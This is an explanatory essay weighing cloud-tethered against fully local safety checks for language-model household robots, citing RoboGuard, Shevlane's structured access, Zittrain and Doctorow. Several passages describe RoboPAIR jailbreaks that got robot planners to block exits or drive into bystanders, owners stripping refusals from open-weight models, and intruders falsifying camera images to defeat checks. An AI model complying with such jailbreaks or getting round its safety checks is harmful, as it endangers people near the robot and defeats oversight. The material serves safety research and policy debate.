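# Cloud-tethered versus fully local control for enforcing robot safety

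## How a language-model robot works and where its safety checks can run

A language-model robot takes instructions in ordinary words and uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to plan what to do. In demonstrations, these robots have unloaded dishwashers and fetched medicine from drawers. The software that steers the robot and the software that checks its plans for danger can each run on a computer inside the robot, on another computer in the owner's home, or on the manufacturer's servers.

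A connection to the manufacturer's servers is a tether if the robot loses some or all of its functions without it. Local control means running the models and safety checks on the robot or the owner's computer, without needing those servers. People who favour the tether point out that an owner can delete or replace anything stored on a machine at home, but not what is stored on a remote server. People who favour local control answer that a connection can drop, may carry pictures of the home, and gives the manufacturer, or anyone who has broken into its systems, a way into every robot sold. How far each concern applies depends on which parts of the robot's software run on the server.

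### From an instruction to a movement

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a chain of three parts: a planner, a vision-language-action model and a low-level controller.

The planner is a language model that also accepts images. It uses the instruction and the camera view to break the job into steps, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, carrying the bowls to the counter, and going back for the cups. These steps come from *Introducing Helix 02*, in which the robot maker Figure describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions, with no human help.

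Planners can take several seconds to respond to a command. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed three commercial models that a humanoid's software reached over the internet and found medians of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command, with occasional waits of 13 seconds. A model on a local graphics card took 1.26 seconds, but it was a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from the network. Some planners are much faster. The Decoder reported that the seven-billion-parameter language half of Figure's original Helix ran seven to nine times a second.

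At these speeds the planner can't steer the arm. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a control loop in which the planner issues one short instruction and the next stage works on it until a stopping condition is met, such as a detector reporting success or a timer running out. The planner issues another instruction only after that.

The next stage is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and the current instruction into robot movements. It produces movements in batches ("action chunks") because one call to the model usually takes longer than one movement. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 open-weight VLAs, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, on two computers small enough for a robot. On the Nvidia computer, a single call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Ten of the 19 configurations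 kept up with a simulated robot that carries out one action every 50 milliseconds. Speed depended much more on how many rounds of computation a model needed to generate its actions than on the model's size.

A manufacturer can also cut the VLA in two. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind put the large part in the cloud, where it answered in under 160 milliseconds, and left a small decoder on the robot to turn each answer into movements. The path from camera image to action took about 250 milliseconds altogether. The robot still received 50 commands a second, because each answer contained a whole chunk of them. (At that rate a quarter-second call has to yield at least 13 actions, or the robot runs out.)

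The low-level controller comes last. It is the on-board software that drives the motors and enforces limits such as force, speed and balance. Figure's controller runs a thousand times a second, and *WB-WAM* (2026), a system for the Unitree G1 humanoid, sends motor commands 500 times a second. These rates leave one or two milliseconds per update, which is too little for a round trip to a distant server. Even *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026), a scheme for moving robot control into the cloud, keeps the motor loop on the robot and moves only the stream of target positions, which needs 10 to 50 updates a second. When the network takes longer than the gap between two targets, the motor loop runs out of targets and the movement becomes jerky.

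Not every robot follows this pattern. HomeBody doesn't use a VLA. Its planner, OpenAI's GPT Astra, directly calls ready-made skills such as navigating, picking up and opening a drawer. Figure keeps a middle stage, but its planner passes goals down as lists of numbers instead of sentences. These differences affect safety because a check can only examine what one stage passes to the next. A sequence of named skills is easy to compare with a rule, but a list of numbers isn't unless the planner also describes its plan in words.

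### Which checks could leave the robot

Robot safety used to mean physical safety: avoiding collisions, falls and excessive force. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) adds semantic safety, which depends on what objects, people and instructions mean in context. Its examples of unsafe behavior include handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A low-level controller can cap the speed and force of the hand holding the blueberry, but those caps don't stop the robot from giving it to the child.

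Catching the blueberry requires a plan check, which tests the robot's proposed actions against safety rules before the robot carries them out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a VLA that runs on the robot, recommends a reasoning model for semantic safety, hardware safety mechanisms, and low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force.

The physical half of that list stays on the robot under almost any design. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* concludes that none of the language models it timed, cloud or local, comes close to the millisecond reaction time of a certified protective stop, and it assigns time-critical limits to on-board monitors. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) tested a robot with planning done on board and again with planning done on a faster computer elsewhere on the local network. The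 component that vetoes dangerous movements took 14 milliseconds both times because it stayed on the robot.

A cloud planner can also stop a robot when people come near, but only as an extra layer on top of the on-board stop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's planner, which developers reach over the internet, halts a humanoid when a person approaches and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same kind of feature in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid use where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The dispute over tethers is therefore mostly about planners and plan checks, where a delay of a second or so is tolerable.

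### A plan check, step by step

The most fully developed example is RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built for robots that plan with a language model. They describe it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), which *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted in February 2026. RoboGuard sits between the planner and the robot's movements. It uses a language model to write constraints and a small piece of conventional software to enforce them.

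The language model receives a description of what the robot can do, a few written rules ("do not harm anyone", for example) and a text map of the scene. The map lists places the robot can reach, the objects and people near each place, and the routes between them. The researchers describe this model as shielded because it never receives the user's instruction, so whatever a user says to talk the planner into something harmful doesn't reach the checker.

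From the rules and the map, the model writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over a sequence of events. Say the map shows a hallway and a kitchen, with a person in the kitchen. Reasoning step by step, the model notes that driving into the kitchen could mean hitting that person, and writes:

`G(!goto(kitchen))`

`G` means "always" and `!` means "not", so the robot must at no point go to the kitchen. Constraints can also involve order and time. `G(goto(doorway) -> F(!goto(doorway)))` requires a robot that enters the doorway to leave it eventually (`F` is "finally"), which permits passing through and rules out blocking the exit. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and" into a single formula:

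$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

Conventional software handles the remaining steps without the language model. It turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as it reads the plan one action at a time. The kitchen rule needs only two states, "fine" and "violated". Take the plan `goto(hallway), goto(kitchen)`. The automaton starts in "fine", stays there after reading `goto(hallway)`, then reads `goto(kitchen)` and moves to "violated", which it cannot leave. Because the plan ends in "violated", RoboGuard rejects it and returns the safety specification in its place, so the robot's next actions must satisfy the constraints. If the plan had stopped in the hallway, RoboGuard would have passed it through unchanged.

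Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second half's output always satisfies the formula, but their proof doesn't cover whether the formula is correct. If the map omits the person, or the language model fails to infer that a hammer can serve as a weapon, the automaton will enforce the wrong constraints. Safety therefore depends heavily on the quality of the model's reasoning. In one set of simulated offices, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the normal version and 12.8% of the time when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step.

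The main test used seven kinds of harmful request, among them blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and driving into a bystander. Each was phrased ten ways and tried in three simulated environments, giving 210 attempts per type of attack. The unguarded planner complied with plainly worded requests only 1.3% of the time. The researchers then used RoboPAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. These attacks succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. With RoboGuard running, the robot still completed all of its harmless tasks.

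For the physical trial, the researchers put the system on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and tried 35 harmful prompts. RoboPAIR succeeded with all of them when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. In one run, the robot had orders to find a person and hit them. Its map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a new constraint and stopped the robot from approaching them.

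These results are good, but they have limits that matter for household robots. A rule that keeps a robot out of any room with a person in it would make it hard for a household robot to serve people. The harmless tasks were jobs like inspecting a plant or counting chairs, and none involved bringing anything to anyone, so the perfect score on them doesn't show that RoboGuard can tell a helpful approach to a person from a dangerous one.

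The planner and the checker were both GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that runs on OpenAI's servers. Although the Jackal carried a capable graphics card, it needed a network connection for its plans and for the language half of its safety check. Using the same model for both roles also raises the chance that the checker will miss the planner's mistakes.

Finally, the attackers could only use prompts. Some could read RoboGuard's internal state and tailor their prompts to it, but none could remove RoboGuard, replace the planner or send commands directly to the motors. The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% therefore measures how well RoboGuard resists malicious prompts, and is not evidence about an owner with administrator access to the robot.

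Each RoboGuard check uses one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured an average processing time of 7.59 seconds per task. Nearly all of that delay must come from the language model, since *GARV* (2026) timed the step that tests a plan against the finished constraints at under a millisecond. In the same benchmark, checkers that make a single call to a small specialised model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and a checker with fixed rules and no language model took almost no time. Sending the check to a server adds little to a processing time of several seconds, so speed is not a strong reason to run a check like RoboGuard's on the robot or off it.

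### What the manufacturer can keep on its servers

"Cloud-connected" covers at least four arrangements, which put different powers in the manufacturer's hands and take different things out of the house.

Under model serving, the manufacturer keeps the model on a server and the robot receives only its outputs. Google offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 this way. A manufacturer may choose model serving for reasons other than control. Sinha and colleagues note that many robot models are too large to run on the robot. Model serving generally requires sending out camera images, and a robot that relies on it for planning has no planner when the server is unavailable. Manufacturers can also sell capable robots without model serving. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a smaller VLA, alongside the served planner, for robots that must work without a connection.

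The manufacturer can instead run only the plan check on its servers, while the planner runs in the home. The robot sends the server its proposed actions and some description of the scene, and the server returns a verdict. A check like RoboGuard's could use a text map rather than video, though a list of the people and objects in someone's bedroom still reveals personal information.

A robot might carry out a harmless plan for someone who has no right to command it, so *AuthGuard-R* (2026) keeps authorization separate from its safety gate. The robot verifies a digitally signed mission token once, then checks before each action that the token is still fresh and covers that action. A manufacturer could issue such permissions as fixed-term leases that expire unless the server renews them. The server would need to identify the robot but would not necessarily need its camera images.

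The manufacturer initiates a remote stop or update command, whereas for the model, the plan check and the permission, the robot sends a request to the server. The robot therefore has to accept instructions that nobody in the house requested. A stop command can halt a robot that has turned out to be dangerous. An update can fix a faulty check on every robot sold, or remove a working one, so remote commands are probably the most powerful of the four. A robot that otherwise runs entirely by itself can still receive them.

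### Who the safeguard is up against

A careless user can create a hazard without meaning harm. Sinha and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen and assumes, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia. This user isn't trying to get around the safety check and may never learn that it exists, so a check on the robot protects them just as well as one on a server, provided it recognises the hazard. RoboGuard's attack figures mostly measure resistance to trickery, which is a different skill from recognising hazards.

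An owner who wants to remove the safeguard is a much harder case. They have the robot and plenty of time, and may be able to install other software or an open-weight model that refuses nothing. Their reasons could be innocent, such as a check that keeps blocking a legitimate job, or violent. The strongest argument for server control concerns this owner.

An outside intruder has no right to use the robot and usually attacks over a network. Sinha and colleagues warn that if a robot depends on cloud computing, an attacker who compromises the connection could issue movement commands, intercept sensor data, or edit warning signs out of the camera images so that the robot enters a hazardous area. Editing the images would defeat even a flawless check of the robot's plan, because the check would rely on false information about the room.

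The manufacturer, or an employee who misuses its systems, can change the rules of a server-side check, look at whatever the robot sends, or withdraw the service. A check that only the manufacturer controls cannot protect the owner from either.

Security researchers more often sort attackers by what they know. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, such as malicious insiders, who have complete knowledge of the system, from grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers, who can only talk to the robot. This works well for comparing prompts, but what a person can change matters more for deciding where a check should run. An owner who understands nothing about language models may still control the power, the network and the software on the robot.

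### When the check doesn't answer

Any check that runs on a server needs a rule for what the robot does when no result comes back. The robot can fail closed, meaning it stops or refuses to act, or fail open, meaning it carries on unchecked.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a remote computer on a fast local network had 300 milliseconds to respond, and it still missed the deadline on 0.4% of decisions. For a robot that makes one decision a second, that is about one missed deadline every four minutes. When the remote computer was late, a slower on-board routine took over, which is possible only if the robot carries enough software to operate on its own.

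Failing closed requires working software on the robot too. A humanoid carrying a stack of bowls would fall over if it cut power to its legs, so "stop" has to mean something like standing still and holding on to the bowls. The low-level controller must be able to do that on its own.

If the robot fails open when it loses its connection, an owner can escape the safety check by keeping the robot from reaching the server. If it fails closed, the owner can't escape the check this way, but anyone able to jam the Wi-Fi or take down the server can disable the robot.

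## The case for keeping checks or models on the manufacturer's servers

The first argument for server control is that owners can eventually alter, delete or replace a plan check that runs on the robot, because they control the computer in their home that it runs on. A safeguard that has to work even against the owner's wishes should therefore run on a machine the owner doesn't control, and the manufacturer's server is the obvious candidate.

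Experience with open-weight language models supports the premise. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals depend on the models' downloadable parameters, and people have found ways to remove them by editing those parameters. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one such method in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Probably few of these models run robots, but a robot that plans with an open-weight language model has the same weakness.

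### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presents the general form of the argument, which applies to AI software of every kind. Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them the means to copy or change it. Usually the model stays on the developer's server, and users send requests and receive outputs but never get the parameters. The paper's main example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that approved customers could reach only over the internet. An older example is a laboratory that prints DNA to order, which can refuse to make a dangerous sequence because it keeps the printer.

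Structured access needs two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use the system and for what. They can be software, such as a filter on the model's outputs, or procedures, such as vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the controls on use or building a copy that lacks them. A developer who trains a model carefully and then publishes it has only controls on use, which anyone can remove by retraining the model.

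Shevlane uses the chatbot DialoGPT to show the limits of publishing a system without its dangerous part. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found replacement code online and had the whole chatbot. No partial release would have allowed only the harmless conversations. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can allow or refuse each request, and can change the rules later.

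Shevlane considers ways to protect a model on the user's own hardware. A developer can disguise its structure, make it stop working properly when someone retrains it, encrypt it so that it needs a key stored in secure hardware, or use licence keys that expire. Shevlane still calls local enforcement "an uphill struggle", because the developer has to protect a machine in someone else's possession and can't see what that person does with it. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that every owner will succeed in removing an on-board check.

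In the same paper, Shevlane makes an exception for self-driving cars, whose software may have to run on board because they can't count on a strong connection. A robot's balance and motor control may have to run on board for the same reason. Its planner can more easily run on a server, because a household robot that loses its connection can often put down the dishes and wait, which a car on a motorway can't do.

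### What a server adds for a robot

Keeping a plan check on a server hides it from the people it is meant to stop. Someone with a copy can test it privately, as often as they like, to find what it misses. If the check runs on a server, the manufacturer receives every attempt and can limit queries or investigate accounts with repeated refusals. Shevlane proposes query limits mainly to stop people from copying a model by collecting its outputs, but the same limits would slow a search for gaps in a safety check. Secrecy is best treated as an extra layer, though, because a check that works only while nobody understands it could fail everywhere after one leak.

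The manufacturer can also compare what happens in different homes. Suppose someone publishes a phrase that gets robots to block a doorway. A robot working alone cannot detect that other robots have received the same request. On a server, the same odd phrase arriving from forty homes in a week would stand out, and the manufacturer could block it for everyone. This requires records of what people ask their robots to do. Shevlane says developers can monitor use while preserving privacy, but that claim concerns text that customers send to GPT-3, which is much less revealing than a map of someone's bedroom.

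Manufacturers can also correct a check faster when it runs on their servers. If a check doesn't flag bleach and ammonia as dangerous together, the manufacturer can fix the rule on its server, and the new version will apply to the next plan from any connected robot. It can just as quickly loosen a rule that keeps stopping a robot from bringing someone their medicine. To correct an on-board check, the manufacturer has to send out an update, which some owners will postpone or refuse.

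On suitable computers, Microsoft Paint generates pictures on the user's own chip, but it first sends the written request to Microsoft's servers for approval. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, an essay on a personal website, describes this arrangement, drawing on Xusheng Li's reverse engineering of Paint. The essay infers that companies keep the check on their servers because they want to change their rules as fast as people find ways around them, they want a central record of abuse, and the law places duties on the provider of an AI service. Microsoft has not given these reasons itself, but a robot manufacturer could have all of them and would also have to worry about its product injuring someone.

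A server can also run a larger model than a robot can carry. The RoboGuard checker stopped fewer attacks when its language model couldn't reason step by step. Larger models generally reason better, so a checker on a server should recognise more hazards. This helps careless owners, who gain nothing from a hidden check. This benefit is the most likely to shrink, because computers small enough for a robot keep improving.

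Finally, the manufacturer can withdraw the service from someone who misuses it. This is more effective if the server runs the planner, because closing the account then leaves the robot without one unless the owner installs a substitute model. If the server only checks plans, the robot still has its own planner, and the manufacturer relies on software in the owner's home to submit plans and carry out only those the server approves. The manufacturer's control of the server is therefore a stronger argument for running the model there than for only checking plans there.

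### OpenAI and the motorised rifle

In January 2025, OpenAI used this power against a homemade weapon. A video had spread showing an engineer, known online as STS 3D, beside a rifle mounted on a machine the size of a washing machine. The engineer announced an attack "from the front left and front right" and told ChatGPT to respond. The rifle swung to both sides and fired what appeared to be blanks. Tangermann reported in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* that the machine used OpenAI's Realtime API, which adds spoken conversation to other software, although it was unclear exactly how the engineer had connected the two.

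OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services to develop or use weapons, and it cut off the engineer's access. It told the news site Futurism that it had "proactively identified" the violation and had told the engineer to stop before Futurism got in touch.

OpenAI says it noticed the misuse but didn't explain how. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the company had viewed the video, so its staff may have learned of the rifle the same way the public did. If so, the case is poor evidence that a server operator can detect misuse from the requests it receives.

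It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI responded. Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reported the cut-off on January 9. OpenAI didn't reveal when the engineer first connected the rifle or how long its servers had been answering the engineer's requests, so the delay could have been days or months.

It is also unclear whether the project continued. LatestLY reported on another clip, which someone else posted on January 16. In it, the rifle shot at black balloons after a spoken command that still began with "ChatGPT". The clip has no recording date and may be older than the cut-off. The engineer didn't reply to Futurism's request for comment.

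The rifle case shows that a provider can withdraw its model after it sees misuse, without touching the machine or knowing where it is. A developer whose model was already on the engineer's own computer could not have done this. But OpenAI cut off access after the shooting. In the video, the rifle fired in response to an openly worded command sent through OpenAI's service, and nothing on OpenAI's servers stopped it. If the rifle had been loaded with live rounds and people had been in front of it, cutting off the account afterwards would not have helped them.

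### Boston Dynamics and the Spot licence

Boston Dynamics has claimed a similar power over robots it has already sold. It put Spot, a four-legged robot for industrial work, on sale online on June 16, 2020, for just under $75,000, according to The Star's *Dog-like robots now on sale in the US* (2020). Buyers had to agree not to arm it or use it to harm or intimidate anyone.

Michael Perry, a vice president at Boston Dynamics, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Gadgets 360 that if a Spot buyer broke the conditions, the company could void the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the software licence. Without a renewal, the robot would eventually deactivate. This arrangement works as a lease and doesn't require the company to run Spot's planner.

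The nearest thing to a public test came in February 2021, when MSCHF, a Brooklyn art group, put a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and invited the public to drive it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the project. TechCrunch reported in *MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot* (2021) that a robot without a renewed licence would stop working when its next firmware update was due. But Boston Dynamics was still "evaluating" whether its terms covered the project, since firing paint in a closed room wasn't obviously harmful, intimidating or illegal. A Vice reporter concluded from the company's public statement that it had no control over a Spot after selling it.

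The event went ahead, and The Conversation reported that it ended with Spot failing to function correctly, but gave no cause. MSCHF had told visitors beforehand that every Spot contained a "backdoor override", but there is no evidence of a deliberate shutdown. There is also no known report of Boston Dynamics deactivating any customer's Spot for breaking the rules.

Boston Dynamics now claims the right to disable a robot without waiting for a renewal date. Under the December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, the licence ends "automatically and immediately" if a customer intentionally uses the robot to harm or intimidate people or animals, or as a weapon. The company "may disable some or all Product functionality" at that point. The clause doesn't specify how the company would learn of the breach, or how it would disable a robot that never connects to the internet.

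Boston Dynamics can act earlier with robots that it rents out. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) lets the company cancel the contract on ten days' written notice, or repossess the robot without notice, if it has credible information that a customer intends to break an important term. A tip-off could therefore prevent some harm, but somebody still has to collect the robot, which is far too slow to stop a plan that the robot is about to carry out.

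Spot's terms are evidence that a manufacturer claims the power to switch off a misused robot, but not that the power works. Neither Spot nor the rifle is an example of a server stopping a harmful plan before it was carried out. In a statement opposing weapons on robots, Boston Dynamics concedes that its commitment "alone is not enough" to deal with all the risks.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

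A power to stop dangerous owners can also serve other purposes. Even when a customer has endangered no one, the clause that lets Boston Dynamics disable an armed Spot applies to a university that bought one at the academic discount and used it for non-academic work, and to "unstructured use" in a home.

OpenAI had likewise decided for itself which uses were acceptable. About a year before the rifle video, as Tangermann noted, it had deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept the ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology was due to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drones in a Pentagon competition, but would not handle weapons or targeting. This distinction may be reasonable, but the engineer in the rifle video had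 no part in making it.

Shevlane gives two replies to the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer. First, someone other than the developer can write the rules. Governments, for example, could decide which capabilities a developer may offer and to whom, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Second, handing out the technology shares power less widely than it seems to. Each user can do as they like with their own copy but gets no say over what anyone else does. A robot owner's neighbour, who may be the person at risk, gains nothing from the owner's freedom to remove a safety check.

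The second reply is persuasive about the neighbour. But the neighbour has no say over a manufacturer's private rules either, so the defence of server control depends heavily on the first reply. The conduct of OpenAI and Boston Dynamics doesn't support that reply, because each company wrote its own conditions and kept the power to decide whether a customer had broken them.

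## The case for running everything on the robot

People who want robots to work without the manufacturer's servers mostly accept that an owner can defeat a safety check stored at home, but they think depending on the manufacturer is worse. They argue that a safety function shouldn't depend on a network, that the person who lives with a machine should have the final say over it, and that outsiders can test only what they can reach. A robot can address one of these concerns and not the others. For example, a sealed on-board check would keep working through an internet outage, but nobody outside the company could examine it and the owner couldn't change it.

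### Reliability

A server-side check works only while the robot, the home network, the internet connection and the manufacturer's servers are all working, whereas an on-board check needs only the robot. An on-board check also tends to fail at a safer moment. If it shares a computer with the planner and that computer fails, there are no new plans to check. A server-side check can fail while the robot is still able to move.

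Valetudo, free software that replaces the manufacturer's cloud service on robot vacuums, exists partly because the manufacturer's servers can be out of reach. According to its documentation, this can happen because the home connection is down or the data centre is on fire. These vacuums already recognise obstacles on board, and a cloud service would be too slow for that, according to Valetudo's *Frequently asked questions*. It is harder to argue for checking plans on the robot, because a server can run a larger model, which may catch more hazards.

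Google DeepMind made the reliability argument when it released a VLA that runs on the robot. According to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind introduces on-device Gemini AI model for robots* (2025), the model needs no data network and suits places with a poor connection or none. However, Google DeepMind proposed handling semantic safety through its Live API, which runs on Google's servers. If a robot built that way lost its connection, it could still move objects but would have no check on whether it should move them.

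The reliability argument therefore supports putting a competent check on the robot. It doesn't justify letting the owner remove that check or forbidding a second one on a server.

### Ownership

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, a chapter of *The Future of the Internet*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008) described tethered appliances as products that are easy to use, hard for their owners to alter and easy for their makers to alter remotely. The term covers any product its maker can change this way, even one that would run well offline. Unlike a toaster, which stays as the shop sold it, a tethered appliance can change overnight, so its buyer has something "rented instead of owned", even after paying the full price.

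Zittrain's main example is a patent case. TiVo, which made digital video recorders, sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar for copying its technology and won. In August 2006 a Texas court gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing boxes that customers already had. Courts don't send officers from house to house to collect counterfeit watches, but EchoStar's boxes regularly checked its servers for updates, so a single update could disable them. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and EchoStar had not yet disabled any boxes.

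Once a company can change products it has already sold, a court or government can order it to do so. Zittrain distinguishes three powers this gives regulators: having products designed so that they can't do a forbidden thing ("preemption"), having particular products changed after sale ("specific injunction"), and using products to watch people ("surveillance"). The FBI secretly ordered a carmaker to turn on the microphones in a customer's car, and the public found out only because the manufacturer objected. Planting a bug used to take several people, any of whom could refuse or talk, but with a tethered appliance the government needs only one company to cooperate.

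All three powers would be stronger over a household robot, which has cameras and can move around the house. But Zittrain concedes that murder would be a good candidate for prevention by design, if that were possible, because few people would choose to tolerate it. The chapter's objections are strongest against the policing of speech and copying, where a court can usually put things right afterwards. They apply less well to a robot, which can break someone's arm. So the chapter is good evidence that other people will want to use a manufacturer's power over its robots, but much weaker evidence that robots should have no remote safeguard.

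In a later chapter, Zittrain looks for ways to make tethered appliances more acceptable instead of abolishing them. Adam Thierer, writing for the Technology Liberation Front, objected that Zittrain had posed a false choice, because tethered and open products can coexist. That is a fair reply about markets as a whole, but it does little to help someone who can afford only a tethered robot.

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2012), in *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, gives a more practical reason to favour the owner. Programmers can't foresee every situation, and the person on the spot often knows something they didn't. For example, a rule that a robot must never enter an occupied bathroom is usually sensible, but it would stop the robot from helping someone who has fallen in there.

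Doctorow also describes how a manufacturer can use its control in a dispute. In 2006, a robotic car park in Hoboken, New Jersey, stopped working with customers' cars inside because of a disagreement over a software licence. The car park's owners paid the bill, although they maintained that they didn't owe it.

However, a robot's owner may not be the person who lives with it. A landlord or a care home could own the robot that helps someone out of bed. Giving the owner final control over the robot would then leave the resident with no protection. Doctorow discusses this problem at length, using rented cars and artificial legs as examples, and admits to having no solution.

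### Inspection

*If you think self driving cars have a trolley problem* (Doctorow, 2015) starts from the same premise as the case for server control, that locks on a machine don't hold when the machine is in its owner's hands. Doctorow asks how the manufacturer of a car programmed to sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians would stop the passenger from reprogramming it. People in Britain could unlock mobile phones with downloaded software or in an illegal shop even before 2002, when the telecoms regulator made clear that unlocking was legal. Afterwards, newsagents and even dry-cleaners offered the service. Doctorow concludes that cars "will never be safe" if they are safe only when nobody can reconfigure them without permission.

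The 2012 talk explains why Doctorow thinks that trying to lock them makes things worse:

1. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden one.
2. Manufacturers therefore install a second program, which watches for the forbidden one and blocks it.
3. An owner who could find the second program could delete it, so the manufacturer has to hide it.
4. An intruder who takes over the hiding place can then use it too, and the owner won't be able to see what the intruder is doing.

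The same secrecy hides faults. *What's Inside the Box* (Doctorow, 2012) gives the example of Carrier IQ, whose phone software could read a user's location and text messages. Doctorow argues that such software is harder to discover when manufacturers stop people from seeing what runs on their own devices.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Cory Doctorow on Software Security and the Internet of Things*, agreed that such locks fail and create new vulnerabilities. But he also thought that people would want some products that stop their owners from making certain changes, and that nobody was close to ready for this problem. His position is less comfortable than Doctorow's and probably more accurate.

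Doctorow proposes an alternative built on a security chip that many computers already contain. When the computer starts, the chip checks a digital signature on the first program to run. That program checks the operating system, which checks everything else. In what Doctorow calls "lockdown", the manufacturer decides which signatures are acceptable and the computer refuses all other software. In "certainty", the owner decides, and the chip reports what it finds. The second arrangement would let a robot's owner tell whether an intruder or an unannounced update had replaced the safety check.

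The third step is the weak point in Doctorow's argument. A manufacturer can publish the code of a plan check and still use signatures to stop anyone, including the owner, from changing it. Publishing the code would help people look for gaps in the check, but the robot would no longer need a place to hide it from its owner.

The argument is also about locks on the device, so it doesn't apply to a model that runs only in the cloud. But a cloud model is even harder for outsiders to examine than a locked one, because the manufacturer can limit their requests and change the model between tests.

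Running the model on the robot doesn't make it easy to understand. The Body Problem's *Designed In*, an essay on connected robots, describes a hypothetical warehouse company that accepts a routine update to its robots' VLA. Grasping improves by four percent in the laboratory, but the robots become twelve percent slower in certain aisles. The company has no test that would reveal the slowdown, and the manufacturer can't list every way retraining changed the robots' behavior. The essay concludes that owners should be able to verify a robot's software, refuse changes and run the robot offline. An owner who can keep the old version can at least run it alongside the new one and compare them, which is impossible if the manufacturer has replaced the only copy on its server.

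### Who makes the case now, and what they sell

Hugging Face, which bought the French robot maker Pollen Robotics in April 2025, is the most prominent company making the argument. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, is mainly concerned with ownership. In The Decoder's *Hugging Face warns that closed-source robots threaten user control*, he calls it "quite a scary world" if one company controls millions of robots in people's homes. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, told Kahn (2025), in *AI company Hugging Face buys humanoid robot company Pollen Robotics*, that open-source software is more secure because more people look for flaws. He cited the backdoor that researchers had found in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, whose software Kahn also describes as open source. If so, the example shows that outsiders can find flaws in open-source software, but also that openness didn't prevent Unitree from selling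 robots with one.

These principles suit Hugging Face's business. It publishes its robot designs, and VentureBeat's *Hugging Face just launched a $299 robot* explains that it earns money from people who would rather buy a robot than build one. According to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026), about 10,000 of Hugging Face's Reachy Mini desktop robots were with customers or on the way by May 2026, and its robot app store had around 200 apps.

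Reachy Mini owners have been able to run the robot's whole conversation app on their own computers only since May. Before then, the app had to send audio to a server, according to Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini goes fully local* (2026). Hugging Face still serves conversations as well. *Reachy Mini talks with an open realtime voice* (Marafioti, Mahla and Frere, 2026) puts these at 15,000 hours a month across 9,000 robots, at 25 cents an hour. That comes to about $3,750 a month, and the company spends less when owners run the software themselves.

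An independent test supports the ownership claim better than the claim of full independence. In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling found that the robot required an internet connection, which Geerling hoped was a bug, since a seller had said all processing was local unless the owner chose otherwise. Even without the connection, Geerling could log in to the robot's computer directly and could have replaced its operating system.

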